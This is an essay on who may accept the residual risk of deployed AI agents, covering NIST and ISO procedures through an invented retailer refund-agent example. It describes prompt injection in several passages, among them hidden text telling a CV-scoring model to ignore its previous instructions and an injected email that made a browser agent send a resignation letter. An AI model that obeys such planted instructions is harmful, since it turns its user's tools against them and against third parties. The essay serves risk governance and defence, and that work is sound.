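# Who may accept the residual risk of deployed AI agents

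## Residual risk and what it means to accept it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal without a person approving every step. It might read a mailbox, query a database, fill in a web form or pay a bill. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People and organisations deploy agents knowing that some of the agents' faults can't be completely fixed. The risk that remains once the chosen safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide that it is tolerable. Risk managers use the term risk acceptance for a recorded decision to operate with a known residual risk.

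There is no settled rule on who may accept the residual risk of an AI agent. US federal agencies reserve the decision for a senior official of the organisation that runs the system. The EU's AI Act divides it between the system's supplier and the organisation using it. Some AI companies have written policies that assign it to their own leadership, and many consumer products leave much of it to the person who switches the agent on. One agent can fall under several of these arrangements.

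### The parties around an agent

In an invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads incoming emails and can issue refunds. The developer is the company that trained the underlying language model. The provider is the party that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, here a software firm that built the agent on that model and sells it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority in its work, here the retailer. The user is whoever switches the agent on or gives it tasks, here a support-desk employee. An affected third party is someone the agent can harm who neither runs nor uses it, such as a customer whose address is in the retailer's database but who has never written to the support desk. A customer who does write in is harder to classify, because they ask the agent for something but have no control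 over how the retailer has set it up.

One company can fill several roles. OpenAI trains models and offers ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, so it is both developer and provider of that product. Someone who uses Atlas for personal tasks is a user with no deployer.

The roles matter because each party sees a different part of the risk. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, explains that a developer often does not know how others will use its system. A deployer, in turn, may not recognise that its use carries risks the developer never considered, and the developer may not disclose how it measures risk. In the retailer's case, the developer knows how its model held up under attack in testing but does not know that anyone has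 connected it to a refund system. The retailer understands that system well but knows little about the model.

### What remains after treatment

NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Residual risk is "risk remaining after risk treatment", a definition NIST takes from an International Organization for Standardization vocabulary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes an organisation should reach, defines the term differently. Under outcome MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents negative residual risks (defined as "the sum of all unmitigated risks") to "both downstream acquirers ...".

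The two wordings differ when a safeguard has only partly reduced a risk. Suppose the retailer installs a filter that stops 19 hostile emails in 20. The risk from the emails that get through plainly remains after treatment, but someone could argue that it no longer counts as unmitigated because the filter has reduced it. "Remaining after treatment" is the safer definition because it clearly includes this risk. The word "sum" is still useful because ten remaining risks that are each tolerable may not be tolerable together.

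In MANAGE 1.4, NIST asks for documentation of residual risk but does not name anyone who should read it and accept the risk it describes. The outcome covers only acquirers and end users, although NIST writes in *Framing Risk* that residual risk also directly affects individuals and communities. A retailer could therefore follow MANAGE 1.4 fully and still leave out the risk to the customer who never wrote in.

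NIST lists accepting a risk as one of four responses, alongside mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. The retailer avoids the risk of fraudulent refunds if it gives the agent no power to issue refunds. It mitigates, or reduces, the risk if it filters the emails or caps the size of a refund. It transfers the risk if it buys insurance, or signs a contract under which the provider repays fraudulent refunds. A transfer moves the cost or handling of a risk to another party but doesn't reduce how often the fraud succeeds. The retailer accepts the risk if it runs the agent knowing that some fraud will get through.

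In practice, organisations combine these responses. Every response except avoidance leaves some risk, and either someone accepts that risk or it goes unexamined. An organisation that has never examined it has not accepted it in the risk manager's sense, because nobody has made or recorded a decision to do so.

Under the outcome MEASURE 2.6 in NIST's framework, an organisation shows that an AI system's residual negative risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST defines as readiness to bear risk to achieve objectives. NIST prescribes no level of tolerance. The framework's closest provision on who decides is GOVERN 2.3, under which executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. This is equally consistent with an executive signing personally and with an executive letting a subordinate sign but answering for the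 result. NIST is revising the framework.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the standard example of a known agent risk that nobody has removed. An attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, shared document or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The text can be invisible to a person, for instance white letters on a white background, while the model still reads it.

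In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the clearest account of why the problem persists, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a similar but older attack in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database executes it. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending the website's own command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the entry as a command, whatever it contains.

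A language model has no such separation. The application joins its own instructions and the outside material into one stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that instructs a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV, so text that should be data acts as an instruction. Developers can train a model to give priority to the real instructions, mark the outside material as data, or try to detect attacks. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but none of them gives the model the boundary between instructions and data that a database has.

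David C therefore prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that an outsider can talk into misusing them. David C writes in one passage that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", but more firmly tells security teams and risk owners (the people accountable for managing particular risks) that it "will remain a residual risk". The argument is about current language models, so a different design could in principle overturn it. For anyone deciding about an agent today, both versions have the same practical implication. David C advises that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

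Developers agree that the risk will remain. OpenAI wrote in December 2025, about its own product, that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) adds that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it gets more done. OpenAI had built an automated attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders did. In one demonstration, which resembles the retailer's situation, the attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent scanned the inbox, found the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks of this type.

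How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. In February 2026, Anthropic published rates for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. According to VentureBeat, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

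The attempts behind those last figures were evidently not independent. If each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always, but the measured rate was only 78.6%. Some set-ups evidently withstand many attempts while others fail early, and a single average hides this difference. Anthropic has since released newer models and tested for prompt injection again in its card for Claude Opus 5, so the Opus 4.6 rates don't indicate how the best current model would perform. They do show that a success rate applies to a particular model, setting and number of attempts.

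The harm from an injection is easier to limit than the weakness is to fix, because a successful injection can do no more than the agent's tools allow. David C therefore emphasises conventional software limits that constrain what the system can do, whatever the model has read. The draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems that NIST (2026) published in November also covers managing the consequences of attacks, as well as mitigation. David C takes a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger cannot issue refunds, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. The retailer's agent breaks this rule, because its whole job is to read strangers' emails and issue refunds.

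### The refund agent in figures

All the figures for the retailer are invented. The agent reads 20,000 emails a month, and one in 1,000 carries hidden instructions to issue a refund that nobody is owed. Of those 20 emails, 5%, or one a month, succeed despite the filter and the other safeguards, and each success costs the retailer $400.

20,000 × 1/1,000 × 5% × $400 = $400 a month

That is the expected loss, an average over many months. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, about 36% of months have no loss, 38% have exactly one fraudulent refund and 26% have two or more. Over a year the retailer should expect to lose about $4,800. If the agent saves it $15,000 a month in staff time, few managers would hesitate to accept that risk.

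The estimate is weak because attackers learn. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it or pass it on. If hostile emails rise to 1 in 100 and half of them succeed, the same calculation gives 100 successes and a loss of $40,000 a month, a hundred times the original estimate, without any change to the agent. The retailer can guard against this with a limit in the refund software itself. A ceiling of $1,000 a day on all refunds the agent issues holds the loss to $30,000 in a thirty-day month, however persuasive the emails become. The ceiling is much safer to rely on than the 5% figure because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

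Now suppose the retailer gives the agent access to customer records so that it can answer questions about past orders. The emails are the same, and one attack a month still gets through. But instead of asking for money, an attacker can now hide instructions that tell the agent to look up other customers and include their names, home addresses and purchases in its reply.

The harm is now different in kind from a fraudulent refund, which comes out of the retailer's own account and which the retailer can write off. Nobody can take back an address once a stranger has it, and for a customer hiding from a violent former partner the consequences could be grave. The harm also now falls on the customers whose records leak, who did not choose the agent, cannot switch it off, and gain little or nothing from the staff time it saves. One successful email might expose one person or thousands, depending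 on how many records the agent can fetch at a time.

The retailer could still produce a figure by estimating its costs from notifying customers, hiring lawyers and losing business, then multiplying by the probability as before. The result would cover only the part of the harm that the retailer itself bears. NIST's notion of tolerance has the same problem. It relies on an organisation's readiness to bear a risk, which is a sensible standard for its own money but a doubtful one for losses that its customers will bear.

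This arithmetic also doesn't settle who may accept the risk. The retailer would have to adopt a rule that a junior employee can approve a sum as small as four hundred dollars a month. For the customer records, the amount is even less useful in deciding who may accept the risk, because the people with the most at stake are outside the company's chain of command.

### Authority, accountability, liability and approval

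Discussions of AI risk often run together four things that can sit with four different people.

Acceptance authority is the recognised power to accept a risk on an organisation's behalf. Suppose the retailer's board authorises the head of operations to accept expected losses of up to $5,000 a month. The head of operations can then accept the refund risk. A support manager who connects the agent to the customer records for convenience exposes the company to a new risk without the authority to accept it, even if the software allows the connection.

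Accountability means having to explain the decision afterwards and face the consequences if it was a bad one. It often goes with authority, and in some standards the risk owner also accepts the residual risk. But the two can belong to different people, and NIST's GOVERN 2.3 permits the head of operations to sign while the chief executive answers to the board. It is worse when accountability falls on someone without authority, such as a security engineer who is blamed for a leak after a superior overruled their objection.

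Legal liability is the duty under the law to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It depends on legislation, court decisions and any contracts between the parties, and the rules differ from place to place. Signing an internal form to accept the risk does not bind the customer whose address leaked. If the law makes the retailer liable, it is liable however carefully the head of operations considered the risk, although a record of that consideration may help in court.

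Approval of a single action is the smallest of the four and probably the easiest to mistake for acceptance. Many agents can show a permission prompt, a pause in which a person confirms or refuses the next step. A support employee who is asked to approve a $900 refund judges only that refund, on the evidence on the screen, and not how often hidden instructions get through, whether the agent should have access to customer records, or whether the retailer should run the agent at all. Like other safeguards, a permission prompt reduces the risk without removing it, because busy people approve things they should not. Someone still has to accept the risk that remains.

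### Accepted and acceptable

A person with full authority can accept a risk that nobody should have accepted. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, discuss this difference between what an organisation accepts and what is ethically acceptable, focusing on robots that keep learning after deployment. They think nobody can align such robots perfectly with human values, so they ask under what conditions the remaining failures are acceptable. They argue that applying every available safeguard does not by itself make a risk acceptable, because the remaining risk may still be too great.

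They compare this to a playground, where children will fall even if a good designer keeps the heights low and the ground soft. We would still want to know how often children fall, which of them are most exposed, and whether another precaution was reasonable. They draw three conditions from this: the residual risk must be limited, it must be justified, and its assessment must remain modifiable.

A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm. Likelihood and severity matter here, as they do for NIST, but so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm can be undone, what resources the system controls, and whether minor risks could add up to a serious one. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, while a rare one may not be if the harm is catastrophic or irreversible. The refund risk fares well by this standard,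 even if fraud becomes common, because refunds have a daily ceiling. Access to the customer records fares badly unless the retailer can restrict the agent to, for example, the record of the verified customer it is answering.

Whether a risk is justified depends on its fairness as well as its size. Van Lier and colleagues draw on the ethicist Behnam Taebi, who distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability. People may put up with a technology because they lack information about it or have no realistic alternative, but that does not make its risks fair. The assessment therefore has to include who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. The retailer both accepts and bears the risk from refunds. It also accepts the risk to customer records, but its customers bear that risk, and few of them will even know that an agent has access to their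 addresses. The retailer might be able to justify this publicly, but pointing out that no customer has complained would not be enough.

The modifiability condition exists because circumstances change. Playground equipment that was safe when it was built has burned children in hotter summers. For the refund agent, the equivalent might be a new wording that gets past the filter, a model update, or a new connection to the customer database. If the retailer cannot reopen its decision, narrow the agent's access or shut the agent down, its original assessment fails this condition even if it was sound when made.

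The authors leave systems based on language models to future work, so applying their conditions to an email agent goes beyond what they claim. The extension seems small, because they take the concept of residual risk from NIST's framework, which covers software as well as robots, and none of the three conditions depends on a machine having a body. A more serious weakness is that the conditions contain no thresholds. Risks must be reduced "as far as reasonably possible", and a retailer and its customers could disagree about what is reasonable.

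Somebody therefore has to apply the conditions. Van Lier and colleagues propose a group to decide whether a system suits a particular setting, which might include domain specialists, practitioners, regulators, social scientists and ethicists. The group could find the residual risk acceptable, find it unacceptable and rule out deployment, or name the changes that would make it acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues do not specify who would oversee this process or what law would require anyone to follow it.

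## The view that a senior official of the organisation running the agent should decide

In information security, a senior manager of the organisation that runs a system has long decided whether its remaining risk is acceptable, and signed for it by name. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) gives the fullest account of the procedure. US federal agencies must follow it under a government-wide policy, Circular A-130, and other organisations may use it. NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework does not specify who should sign.

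NIST uses the term "authorizing official" for the person who signs, a senior official or executive with the authority to take formal responsibility for operating a system. In a federal agency, only government personnel can hold the role, so a contractor that runs a system for an agency cannot accept the risk on the agency's behalf.

### Why the decision goes to whoever answers for the work

Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. The main argument for choosing such a person is that both the benefits and the harms of the decision affect them. If a security team decided, it would be blamed for every breach and get little credit for the staff time an agent saves, so it would have reason to refuse too often. The team that built the agent would have reason to approve too often. At the retailer, the head of operations benefits if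 the refund agent saves $15,000 a month in staff time, but also has to explain the fraudulent refunds. NIST considers balancing security and privacy against mission or business needs essential to an acceptable decision.

Control of the budget also lets an official pay for a better filter and then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, instead of having to say yes or no to the risk as it stands. The authorizing official can stop the system as well, if they later change their mind.

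The other half of the case is that one named person should be responsible for the decision. If five managers each approve part of an agent, each can believe that somebody else checked the risk from hostile emails. An authorizing official may appoint a designated representative to gather evidence, analyse the risk and run the process from day to day. The representative may not make the authorization decision or sign the document, which prevents the decision from passing to someone junior enough to be told what to conclude.

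Under this rule, the organisation still chooses its authorizing official, and the head of an agency can assign the role to officials at lower levels. A system shared by several organisations can have co-authorizing officials, who record their agreement in its security and privacy plans. However, an authorizing official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk to anyone else.

### The Authorize step, task by task

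NIST's framework has seven steps. An organisation prepares, categorises the system by the harm its failure could cause, selects safeguards (which NIST calls controls), implements them, and assesses whether they work. It authorises the system and then monitors it. The Authorize step has five tasks, and only one is assigned to the authorizing official alone.

| Task | Who is responsible | Who advises or supports |
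|---|---|---|
| R-1: assemble the authorization package | System owner, with the senior privacy official where the system handles personal data | Security and privacy officers, head of information security, control assessor |
| R-2: determine the risk | Authorizing official or designated representative | Risk executive, heads of information security and privacy |
| R-3: choose a response | Authorizing official or designated representative | The R-2 advisers, the system owner, engineers |
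| R-4: decide | Authorizing official only | Risk executive, chief information officer, heads of information security and privacy, designated representative |
| R-5: report the decision | Authorizing official or designated representative | System owner, heads of information security and privacy |

In R-1 the system owner, who at the retailer might be the support-desk manager, puts the evidence together in a package. It contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the known faults and how the organisation plans to correct them. A control assessor tests whether the safeguards work as intended and writes the assessment reports. The authorizing official decides how independent the assessor must be, subject to law and policy.

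When another company supplies some of the safeguards, the organisation has to make sure that company provides the information needed for the decision. This is hard for the retailer, which bought its agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model. If neither company will describe how the model behaved under attack, the package will lack that information, and the authorizing official has to decide whether to proceed without it.

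In R-2, the authorizing official or representative uses the evidence to judge how large the risk is, working with the head of information security and, where personal data is involved, the senior privacy official. A risk executive, a person or group that looks at risk across the whole organisation, can add information that the package may not contain, such as how much risk the organisation will tolerate and which other systems depend on this one. The decision document includes this input where relevant, so an official who goes ahead against a warning leaves a record of having received it.

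In R-3 the organisation chooses how to respond to each risk. If it decides to reduce a risk, the work goes into the plan of action, and the assessor tests the repaired safeguard and adds the new findings without changing the original results. If it decides to accept the risk, the fault stays in the assessment report and the organisation watches for changes in the threat, likelihood or impact. NIST writes that the authorizing official is "the only person who can accept risk", and concludes that the official has to review the reports and plans and determine which faults need repair before the system runs.

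In R-4, the authorizing official makes the decision after consulting the risk executive, but NIST does not require the two to agree. If the authorizing official and the senior privacy official disagree about personal data, NIST refers the case to Circular A-130. If the risk is unacceptable and the organisation cannot quickly reduce it, the authorizing official denies authorization, and a system that is already running has to stop.

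The procedure also includes an authorization to use, for an agency that wants to use a system another federal body has already authorised. The agency can rely on the other body's evidence and avoid a costly assessment, but its own authorizing official still has to accept the risk to its information.

Under R-5, other officials are told about the decision and any serious weaknesses, and can check whether the organisation's accepted risks are still tolerable in combination.

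### Conditions, expiry and ongoing authorization

An authorization to operate comes with terms and conditions that the system owner must follow. The official might limit the number of users or the hours of operation, require more logging, or switch off some functions. The authorization also has a termination date, which the official can bring forward at any time if concern about the system grows. The official can rescind the authorization if the owner breaks the terms, and failure to keep up an effective monitoring programme may be reason enough to do so.

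The official can also authorise a system for a short period so the organisation can test it in real conditions before every safeguard is in place. This seems useful for agents, whose behaviour in a live mailbox is hard to predict from a laboratory test. The retailer could let its agent handle refunds for one product line for three weeks, then decide about the other lines.

A system can be placed under ongoing authorization, which has no expiry date, only if it has had a complete initial review and the organisation has a monitoring programme that checks the safeguards rigorously and often enough. The authorizing official then issues a new decision document that replaces the expiry date with a review frequency. At each review, the official examines the system's current state and either acknowledges that the risk is still acceptable or demands further action. Particular events can also trigger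 a review.

Under ongoing authorization, NIST still holds the official responsible for "explicitly understanding and accepting" the risk of continued operation, however automated the reporting becomes, so the approval is not permanent. But NIST lets each organisation decide how formal the acknowledgement has to be, and in a badly run organisation the review could be reduced to a click on a dashboard.

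A 2026 mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, strengthens the case for continuing review. It shows that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system can withstand every adversarial prompt. According to NIST, the proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and does not show attackers how to find the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails often, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. An assessment report on the retailer's filter can therefore cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. The report may go out of date because the developer has changed the model, or even when nobody has touched the agent.

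### Risk owners and designated management

Two international standards also place acceptance inside the organisation, but with different people. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the standard for managing information security, requires the organisation to have the risk owners approve its plan for treating risks and accept the residual risks. ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a similar standard for managing AI, requires "designated management" to do both.

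Unlike an authorizing official, who is responsible for a whole system, a risk owner is responsible for a particular risk. Under ISO/IEC 27001 the retailer could make its finance director the owner of payment fraud and its head of customer service the owner of customer data. Each would probably understand their own risk better than the head of operations does. This division works less well when one attack involves both risks. A hostile email might get the agent to look up a real order and use the details to support a convincing refund claim. Each owner could have accepted a modest risk without considering the two together, whereas an authorizing official has to consider the agent as a whole.

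The phrase "designated management" means that managers decide, but the organisation chooses which ones. It could designate a single executive whose role is close to an authorizing official's, or a committee in which nobody feels personally responsible. Neither standard has a rule as firm as NIST's rule against delegation.

### Fitting the procedure to AI agents

On a page of answers about its AI security work, NIST says that the framework is technology neutral and that organisations can apply it to any type of information system without modification, so AI needs no special version of the procedure. NIST does plan to adapt the list of safeguards through control overlays, which are versions of its general catalogue of controls adjusted for one technology or setting. An overlay would affect what goes into the retailer's security plan and what the assessor tests, but not who signs.

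The overlays for agents do not exist yet. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. As of 20 October 2026, the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists only the concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI. (NIST renamed the project because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing.) Overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents are still among the five proposed use cases. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes such agents as able to make decisions and act with limited human supervision, which fits the refund agent well.

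The outline for predictive AI suggests how an agent overlay might work. It assumes that the organisation already has ordinary security policies, that the AI system falls in the "moderate impact" category, and that the standard controls for that category are running (NIST, 2026). The overlay then adds or adjusts controls for the AI. Organisations can combine overlays and do not have to use any. A retailer that wanted to follow NIST today would have to work out the agent-specific controls for itself. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks, open for comment until 18 December 2026, could at least help the retailer's assessor decide what to test.

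*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework from Singapore, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which starts from what an agent can do rather than from the tools it uses. One capability on its list is "business transactions", such as processing payments within authorised limits, and refunds belong there. The retailer's agent also has the capability for official communication, because it writes to customers in the company's name without a person checking. If the retailer connects it to the customer records, it gains a third capability, file and data management.

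The organisation considers how each capability, component and design feature could fail through the agent's own mistakes, manipulation from outside, or a faulty tool. It scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and sets a threshold for each score. The framework attaches controls to the risks that pass these thresholds. In one invented example, an agent that researches topics on the web has 38 applicable risks. With thresholds of three for impact and four for likelihood, ten remain, and the team has to adopt or adapt 17 controls.

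Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk even after this. Filters trained on past prompt injections may miss new ones, and two capabilities can together create a risk that neither creates alone. They say the organisation has to take further measures if the residual risk is unacceptable, but they don't say who judges whether it is. A central governance team checks and audits the developers' forms, which is closer to the work of NIST's control assessor and risk executive than to that of its authorizing official.

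The thresholds also let an organisation accept risks without anyone signing for them. In the web-research example, 28 of the 38 risks drop out before the team chooses any controls for them. The retailer might reasonably score fraudulent refunds at five for likelihood but only two for impact, since it expects to lose $400 a month. With an impact threshold of three, that risk would drop out, although a clever attacker could raise the loss to $30,000. If a risk has to reach both thresholds, as the worked examples suggest, a catastrophic but unlikely failure could also drop out. An organisation that uses this framework with NIST's procedure should have its authorizing official approve the thresholds and see a list of the risks they removed.

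Wang and Liu (2026) address authority more directly in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*. They write about software development, where one developer can now set many agents to work at once. An organisation's output then grows much faster than its capacity to judge the results. In their example, agents add a new status to an online shop's order system and quickly update the payment service, tests and documentation to match. Somebody still has to decide what happens if a customer's payment arrives after the order has expired, and accept the risk that the decision is wrong.

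One proposal classifies organisations by who has independent authority to accept residual risk. It calls each holder a responsibility anchor. Agents can produce changes, proposals and evidence, but this work never gives them the authority to accept the residual risk. An organisation may have one anchor with the final say or several who must agree. The number of approvals does not show which kind it is, because five people may have to approve a change that one executive can still decide alone by overruling them. A safety or compliance authority is a separate anchor only if the organisation cannot normally go ahead without its acceptance.

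In Wang and Liu's terms, the authorizing official in NIST's procedure has many advisers but is usually the only anchor. Wang and Liu present their framework as a theory that still needs testing, and it concerns changes to software rather than an agent that answers customers, but the principle carries over easily. If the refund agent reported that its own filter was working well, the report could go into the package as evidence, but the head of operations would still have to decide.

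### The refund agent's acceptance record

Suppose the retailer follows the procedure voluntarily, with its head of operations as authorizing official. The support-desk manager assembles the package. A tester from outside the support team attacks the agent with hostile emails and finds that 5% succeed. The software firm that sold the agent passes on the model developer's published test results but has no results for refund systems. The retailer's privacy officer reviews the plan and objects to a proposed connection to the customer records.

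The estimate of $400 is well within the head of operations' limit of $5,000 a month, but the ceiling of $1,000 a day would allow $30,000 of fraud in a bad month. The terms of the authorization can close this gap by requiring the finance team to check each day's refunds within two days, and by removing the agent's refund tool as soon as confirmed fraud in any thirty days reaches $2,000. Confirmed fraud is below $2,000 until the check that triggers the removal. That check can add at most $1,000, and the two days not yet checked can add at most another $2,000, so the total stays below $5,000.

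$2,000 + $1,000 + $2,000 = $5,000

The loss therefore stays under $5,000, provided the finance team recognises fraudulent refunds. The trigger also tests the estimate. Reaching $2,000 takes five successful attacks of $400 each. If 20 hostile emails arrive each month and each independently has a 5% chance of success, that should happen in fewer than one month in 300. If it happens in the second month, the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

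NIST requires the decision document to contain the decision, its terms, an expiry date or review frequency, and any events that trigger a review. The other entries below come from the package and the advisers, and a retailer would be wise to keep them in the same place.

| Entry | What the retailer would write |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent, with the versions of its model and filter; it can read the support mailbox, send replies and issue refunds |
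| Decision | The head of operations authorises the agent to operate |
| Risk accepted | Hidden instructions in emails will cause some fraudulent refunds, at an expected cost of $400 a month |
| Risk not accepted | Disclosure of customer records; the agent has no connection to them |
| Evidence | Independent test with hostile emails, 5% successful; no results from the supplier on refund systems |
| Terms | Refunds of no more than $1,000 a day in total; a log of every refund; a finance check within two days |
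| Faults to correct | The filter misses instructions in attached images; the supplier will deliver a fix within 30 days |
| Expiry | 90 days after signature |
| Events that trigger a review | $2,000 of confirmed fraud in any thirty days; a new model; a new tool or data source |
| Advice received | The head of security supports a limited launch; the privacy officer opposes access to customer records |
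| Signature | Name, position and date |

The entry on customer records is probably the most useful one, because it requires a new decision before anyone connects the database. Without it, a support manager could connect the database a month later and believe that the original approval covered it. Someone other than the head of operations must have the authority to make the new decision, because the board's limit covers only the company's own money.

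### Signing without understanding

A common worry about this approach is that the official signs a document they do not understand. An authorization package can be long, and a busy official may read only the executive summary. NIST itself warns that authorizing officials may take a narrow or local view without fully understanding the risks their decisions create for the whole organisation. AI agents add a further difficulty, because even the company that trained the model can't fully explain why one hostile email manipulates the agent and another fails.

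Defenders of the model can reply that the official does not need an engineer's understanding. The official has an assessor to test the safeguards, a head of security to interpret the results and a risk executive to supply the wider view that NIST worries about. The official can also ask for more evidence or grant authorization for only a short period, and has a reason to ask awkward questions because they will have to answer for the decision.

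This reply works fairly well for an agent that issues refunds. The head of operations needs to know how much the agent can pay out in a day, how quickly the finance team would notice fraud, and who can switch the agent off. None of that depends on how a language model works. The reply is weaker for an agent that can browse the web, write code and use a dozen company systems, because the worst case depends on what the model might do. It would help if officials had to state the worst plausible outcome in their own words before signing. NIST's procedure records which evidence the official received, but does not test whether the official understood it.

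An official who answers for the work may not feel an agent's benefits and losses equally, which is a problem for the argument that they should decide because they feel both. Savings from an agent appear in this quarter's budget, while a serious leak may never happen, or may happen after the official has moved to another job. The same official decides how independent the assessor has to be. NIST asks organisations to avoid conflicts of interest when one person holds several risk management roles, but in its own design the authorizing official's department normally gains from the system.

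### Harm to people outside the organisation

The authorizing official must count harm to outsiders, because NIST's description of the decision task lists risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation alongside risk to the organisation. The assessment therefore has to include risk to the customer who never wrote to the support desk.

That customer has no part in the decision. Everyone with a role in the five authorization tasks belongs to the organisation or works for it. In an earlier task, the organisation identifies the system's stakeholders, but they have no say in the decision. The package goes to the organisation's own officials, who protect it because it describes weaknesses that an attacker could use. This secrecy is reasonable, but it usually prevents the people at risk from finding out what risks an official has accepted for them.

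One reply is that the senior privacy official represents them. That official reviews the package for any system that handles personal data, and can dispute how the organisation intends to protect that data. In a federal agency, the authorizing official also works for a government that voters can remove, whereas the retailer's head of operations answers to a board, and the board to shareholders. A privacy officer at the retailer may be conscientious and persuasive, but would have no veto under NIST's procedure and works for the company that wants the agent.

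Newer US guidance does involve outsiders, but only after something has gone wrong. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists coordination with affected parties among ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of an incident covers actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take, so it would exclude a leak caused by hidden instructions in an email.

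Wang and Liu's idea of several anchors suggests a stronger remedy. The retailer could require both its privacy officer and its head of operations to accept the risk of any agent that can read customer records, and forbid the chief executive to waive the privacy officer's acceptance. NIST's provision for co-authorizing officials could allow something similar. This would give customers' interests real weight in the decision, but the person representing them would still be an employee. The group of specialists, regulators and ethicists that van Lier and colleagues propose would be more independent, although it might also include none of the retailer's customers.

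The argument for the authorizing official is therefore strongest when the organisation that gains from an agent also bears most of the harm. This is true of fraudulent refunds, and it is hard to think of anyone better placed than the head of operations to decide about them. With the customer records, the head of operations would be weighing savings for the company against harm to other people. Referring the decision to the chief executive would not change that, because the chief executive would face the same trade-off.

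## The view that the maker should decide and outsiders should check

Under medical device regulation, a company that makes an infusion pump, or software that looks for disease in scans, judges whether the risks left in its design are acceptable. For devices that could do serious harm, an outside body examines that judgement before the product goes on sale. A hospital manager then decides whether to buy the pump, and a doctor decides whether to use it on a particular patient, but neither formally accepts the risks left in its design.

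The procedure comes from the international standard ISO 14971. Its third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), covers software as well as hardware, and ISO confirmed it as current in March 2025. Makers of other products may also use the process. A refund agent is not a medical device, so the software firm that sells it to the retailer would be following the standard by choice.

### What the maker knows and can change

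If the agent's lookup tool returns every customer with a similar name, the retailer can complain, set its own limits on the agent or stop using it. The software firm knows why the tool does this and can rewrite it to return a single record, which fixes the problem for every retailer that uses the agent.

The firm is also better placed to see the full size of a risk. Suppose it has sold the same agent to 200 retailers, each losing $400 a month to one successful attack. Each retailer sees a trivial loss, but together they lose $80,000 a month, or $960,000 a year.

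The same scale makes changes easier to notice. If attackers' success rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a single retailer goes from about one fraudulent refund a month to two, which could easily be bad luck. Across 200 retailers, the monthly total goes from about 200 to about 400, which is unmistakable if the retailers report their losses.

The case for this view also depends on when the maker sets its limit. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer writes down its criteria for acceptable risk before it has the results. A firm that learns, after two years of work on an agent, that 5% of attacks succeed will be tempted to find reasons why 5% is acceptable. If it had already committed to a limit of 1%, it would have to improve the agent or openly change the limit, and a reviewer could see which it had done.

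The weakness of this view is that the maker profits from deciding to sell. Setting criteria in advance reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because the maker also writes the criteria, so the regulators add an outside check.

### The procedure from policy to release

Top management begins by setting a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. Agarwal's *5 Elements of a Risk Management Policy* says the policy must be based on applicable regulations, international standards, stakeholder concerns and the generally acknowledged state of the art. "State of the art" means what professionals currently accept as good practice, which may not be the most advanced technology. ISO requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable level of risk.

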